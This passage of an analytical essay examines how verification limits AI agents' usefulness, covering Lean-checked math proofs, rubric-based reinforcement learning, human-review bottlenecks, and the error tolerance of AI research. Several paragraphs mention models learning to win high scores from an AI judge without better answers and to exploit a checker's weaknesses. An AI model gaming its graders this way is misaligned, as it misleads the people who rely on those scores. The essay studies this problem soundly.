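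Wrong answers that pass the check also do harm. In the example with 300 right and 70 wrong accepted answers, the system does more harm than good if a wrong answer is more than 4.3 times as harmful as a right one is useful. Stroebl and colleagues found that once they counted this harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts were free. A problem the agent still hasn't solved after many attempts is probably hard, so an answer that finally passes is more likely to be a mistake the tests missed. For weak models and harmful errors, the best number of attempts was sometimes zero.

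### Mathematics, where checking works

Mathematics has a nearly perfect checker in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI can write a proof so that a computer verifies every step. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

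An employee who succeeded at only 9% of tasks would soon be fired, but failed attempts at mathematics problems waste little computing power. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. If the failed attempts used as much, each of the 372 solved problems took the equivalent of 32 hours, failures included. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The company therefore got its results mainly by trying many problems, rather than by trying each one many times.

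About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, points out that none of the three had Lean code. That is weak evidence for Lean's value, because a single error was more likely than not to fall among the manuscripts without code. Better evidence is that a proof that depends on a wrong sign doesn't compile in Lean.

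Lean verifies that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Experts can usually spot such errors quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed it did. Lean still leaves people with much less work, because reading a statement usually takes far less time than checking a long proof.

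This kind of checking is also spreading beyond AI companies. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

### Work without a fast, objective check

Most office work has no equivalent of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. An agent may write ten marketing plans, one of which is excellent, but the company gains nothing from the extra attempts unless it can tell which plan is the excellent one.

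The lack of a check also makes training harder, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes agents that search financial documents. Only a specialist can judge whether such an agent has worded a search well, and specialists don't have time to score as many attempts as training requires.

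Developers therefore often use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge uses to score answers. The weakness is that the model learns to get high scores from the judge without giving better answers. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Rubric Curriculum RL* by having the judge compare answers in pairs and changing the criteria as training goes on. Their model kept improving past 1,000 training steps, while models trained with other methods stopped improving within a few hundred. The method needs no new human feedback, but it works only where judging an answer is easier than producing one.

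Witkin claims that the gains from reinforcement learning hold in mathematics and programming but collapse elsewhere. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports part of this. Models trained with a program that checks answers soon stopped improving at open-ended tasks. But models improved at those tasks when their answers were scored by a reward model, an AI that predicts how good people would find an answer. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model also improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics directly. The experiments used small models that gave single replies without lengthy reasoning, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours.

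People also disagree about how accurate the scores have to be. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous scores, whereas Stroebl and colleagues warn that models may learn to exploit a checker's weaknesses. Both can be right, because random errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a judge that always prefers confident answers trains the model to sound confident. AI judges seem to make many consistent errors of this kind. When *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two types of AI judge, one repeated nearly all of the other's confident mistakes.

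Reinforcement learning thus seems to carry over to open-ended work better than AI reviewing does. Training can raise an agent's success rate without giving users a better way to find the remaining errors. This still helps a lot, because a more accurate agent doesn't need as strong a checker.

### The limit set by human review

If AI can't do the checking, people have to, and their time limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose people keep a share r of the original work, including review, and AI does the rest s times as fast:

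total speed-up = 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ s)

If people still do 20% of a job and AI does the rest 20 times as fast, the whole job gets done 4.2 times as fast. Doubling the AI's speed raises this only to 4.5 times, while halving the human share to 10% raises it to 6.9 times. Once AI is fast, a company therefore gains more from AI whose work needs less review than from faster AI.

Companies can also get around the limit by doing more of the work that has become easier. Thomas Kwa, who led the study that introduced METR's time horizon, examined this in 2026 using the eightfold rise in the code that each Anthropic contributor adds per day. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If each piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, then by the formula above, research and the amount of code could each at most double. The eightfold rise suggests that extra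 code partly replaces other work. A researcher might test five versions of an idea instead of working out which is best.

Kwa's simplest model lets code and other work substitute for each other to some extent:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This estimate hardly changes over a wide range of assumptions about how easily one kind of work replaces the other. Very little substitution would fit the data only if coding were more than 23 times as fast and took up less than 17% of researchers' time, which Kwa considers implausible.

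The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this increase lowers the gain from 2.8 to 2.1. If half of the remaining code is barely useful, the gain falls to about 1.5. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

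Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make software progress about 1.8 times as fast with the same research compute. Overall progress, which also depends on training compute, would be only about 1.4 times as fast, near the low end of what METR later considered plausible for Anthropic.

Anthropic's engineers can't be reviewing eight times as much code as carefully as they used to. If review once took a tenth of their time, it would now take 80%. They have probably handed much of the checking to tests and AI, or accepted more mistakes, so the share of the work that humans do isn't fixed.

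### Whether AI research tolerates errors

Unreliable agents can do much of the work in AI research, because failed experiments do little harm and tests reveal many errors. A company also needs only a few good ideas, so it can make many attempts and keep the best.

Retesting can make up for a very low success rate. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a training method, of which 20 are real improvements. A small experiment passes 90% of the real improvements and, through random noise, 5% of the useless changes. That leaves 18 real improvements and 49 useless changes, so 73% of the changes that passed are useless. Repeating the experiment on those 67 changes with new random numbers leaves about 16 real improvements and two or three useless changes. This works much better than asking another AI judge, which would repeat the first judge's mistakes, because the random noise is different in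 each experiment.

Repeating an experiment does not reveal every error, however. A change may help small models and harm large ones, or a bug may distort the original experiment and the repeat in the same way. Rerunning GPT-6 Astra's pilot study for Epoch AI with the same limit on answer length, for example, would have produced the same false finding. Other papers may then build on the mistake, as two of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts did.

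Errors are hardest to make up for in the largest training runs. These runs use much of a company's computing power for months, so nobody can make ten attempts and keep the best. Companies can reduce the risk by testing on smaller models first and by regularly saving the model so that they can return to an earlier version after a fault, but neither helps if a problem appears only at full size.

Choosing research directions has the slowest feedback. A company may not find out for a year whether it picked the right one, and even then it rarely knows what the alternatives would have achieved. Retrying is therefore hardly possible, and there is little feedback to train on. AI also looks weak at this kind of judgement so far, since METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

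Most routine work in AI research can therefore tolerate errors, but a few of the most important decisions cannot. Unreliable agents can still start the feedback loop in the AI Futures Model, so the reliability argument is a poor reason to doubt that AI research will accelerate, though it is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do that research alone, as the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone requires.

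Suppose people keep doing the fifth of AI research that tolerates errors least, and agents do the rest 20 times as fast. Researchers then work 4.2 times as fast overall, and by Greenblatt's formula software progress is 2.2 times as fast with the same research compute. This acceleration is large but limited, since even infinitely fast agents would raise software progress to only 2.4 times the current rate. If making AI reliable enough for AGI would otherwise take three years of software progress, it would then take about 16 months. Less time would be saved if ideas became harder to find, or if reliability depended on slow feedback from real jobs rather than on better software.
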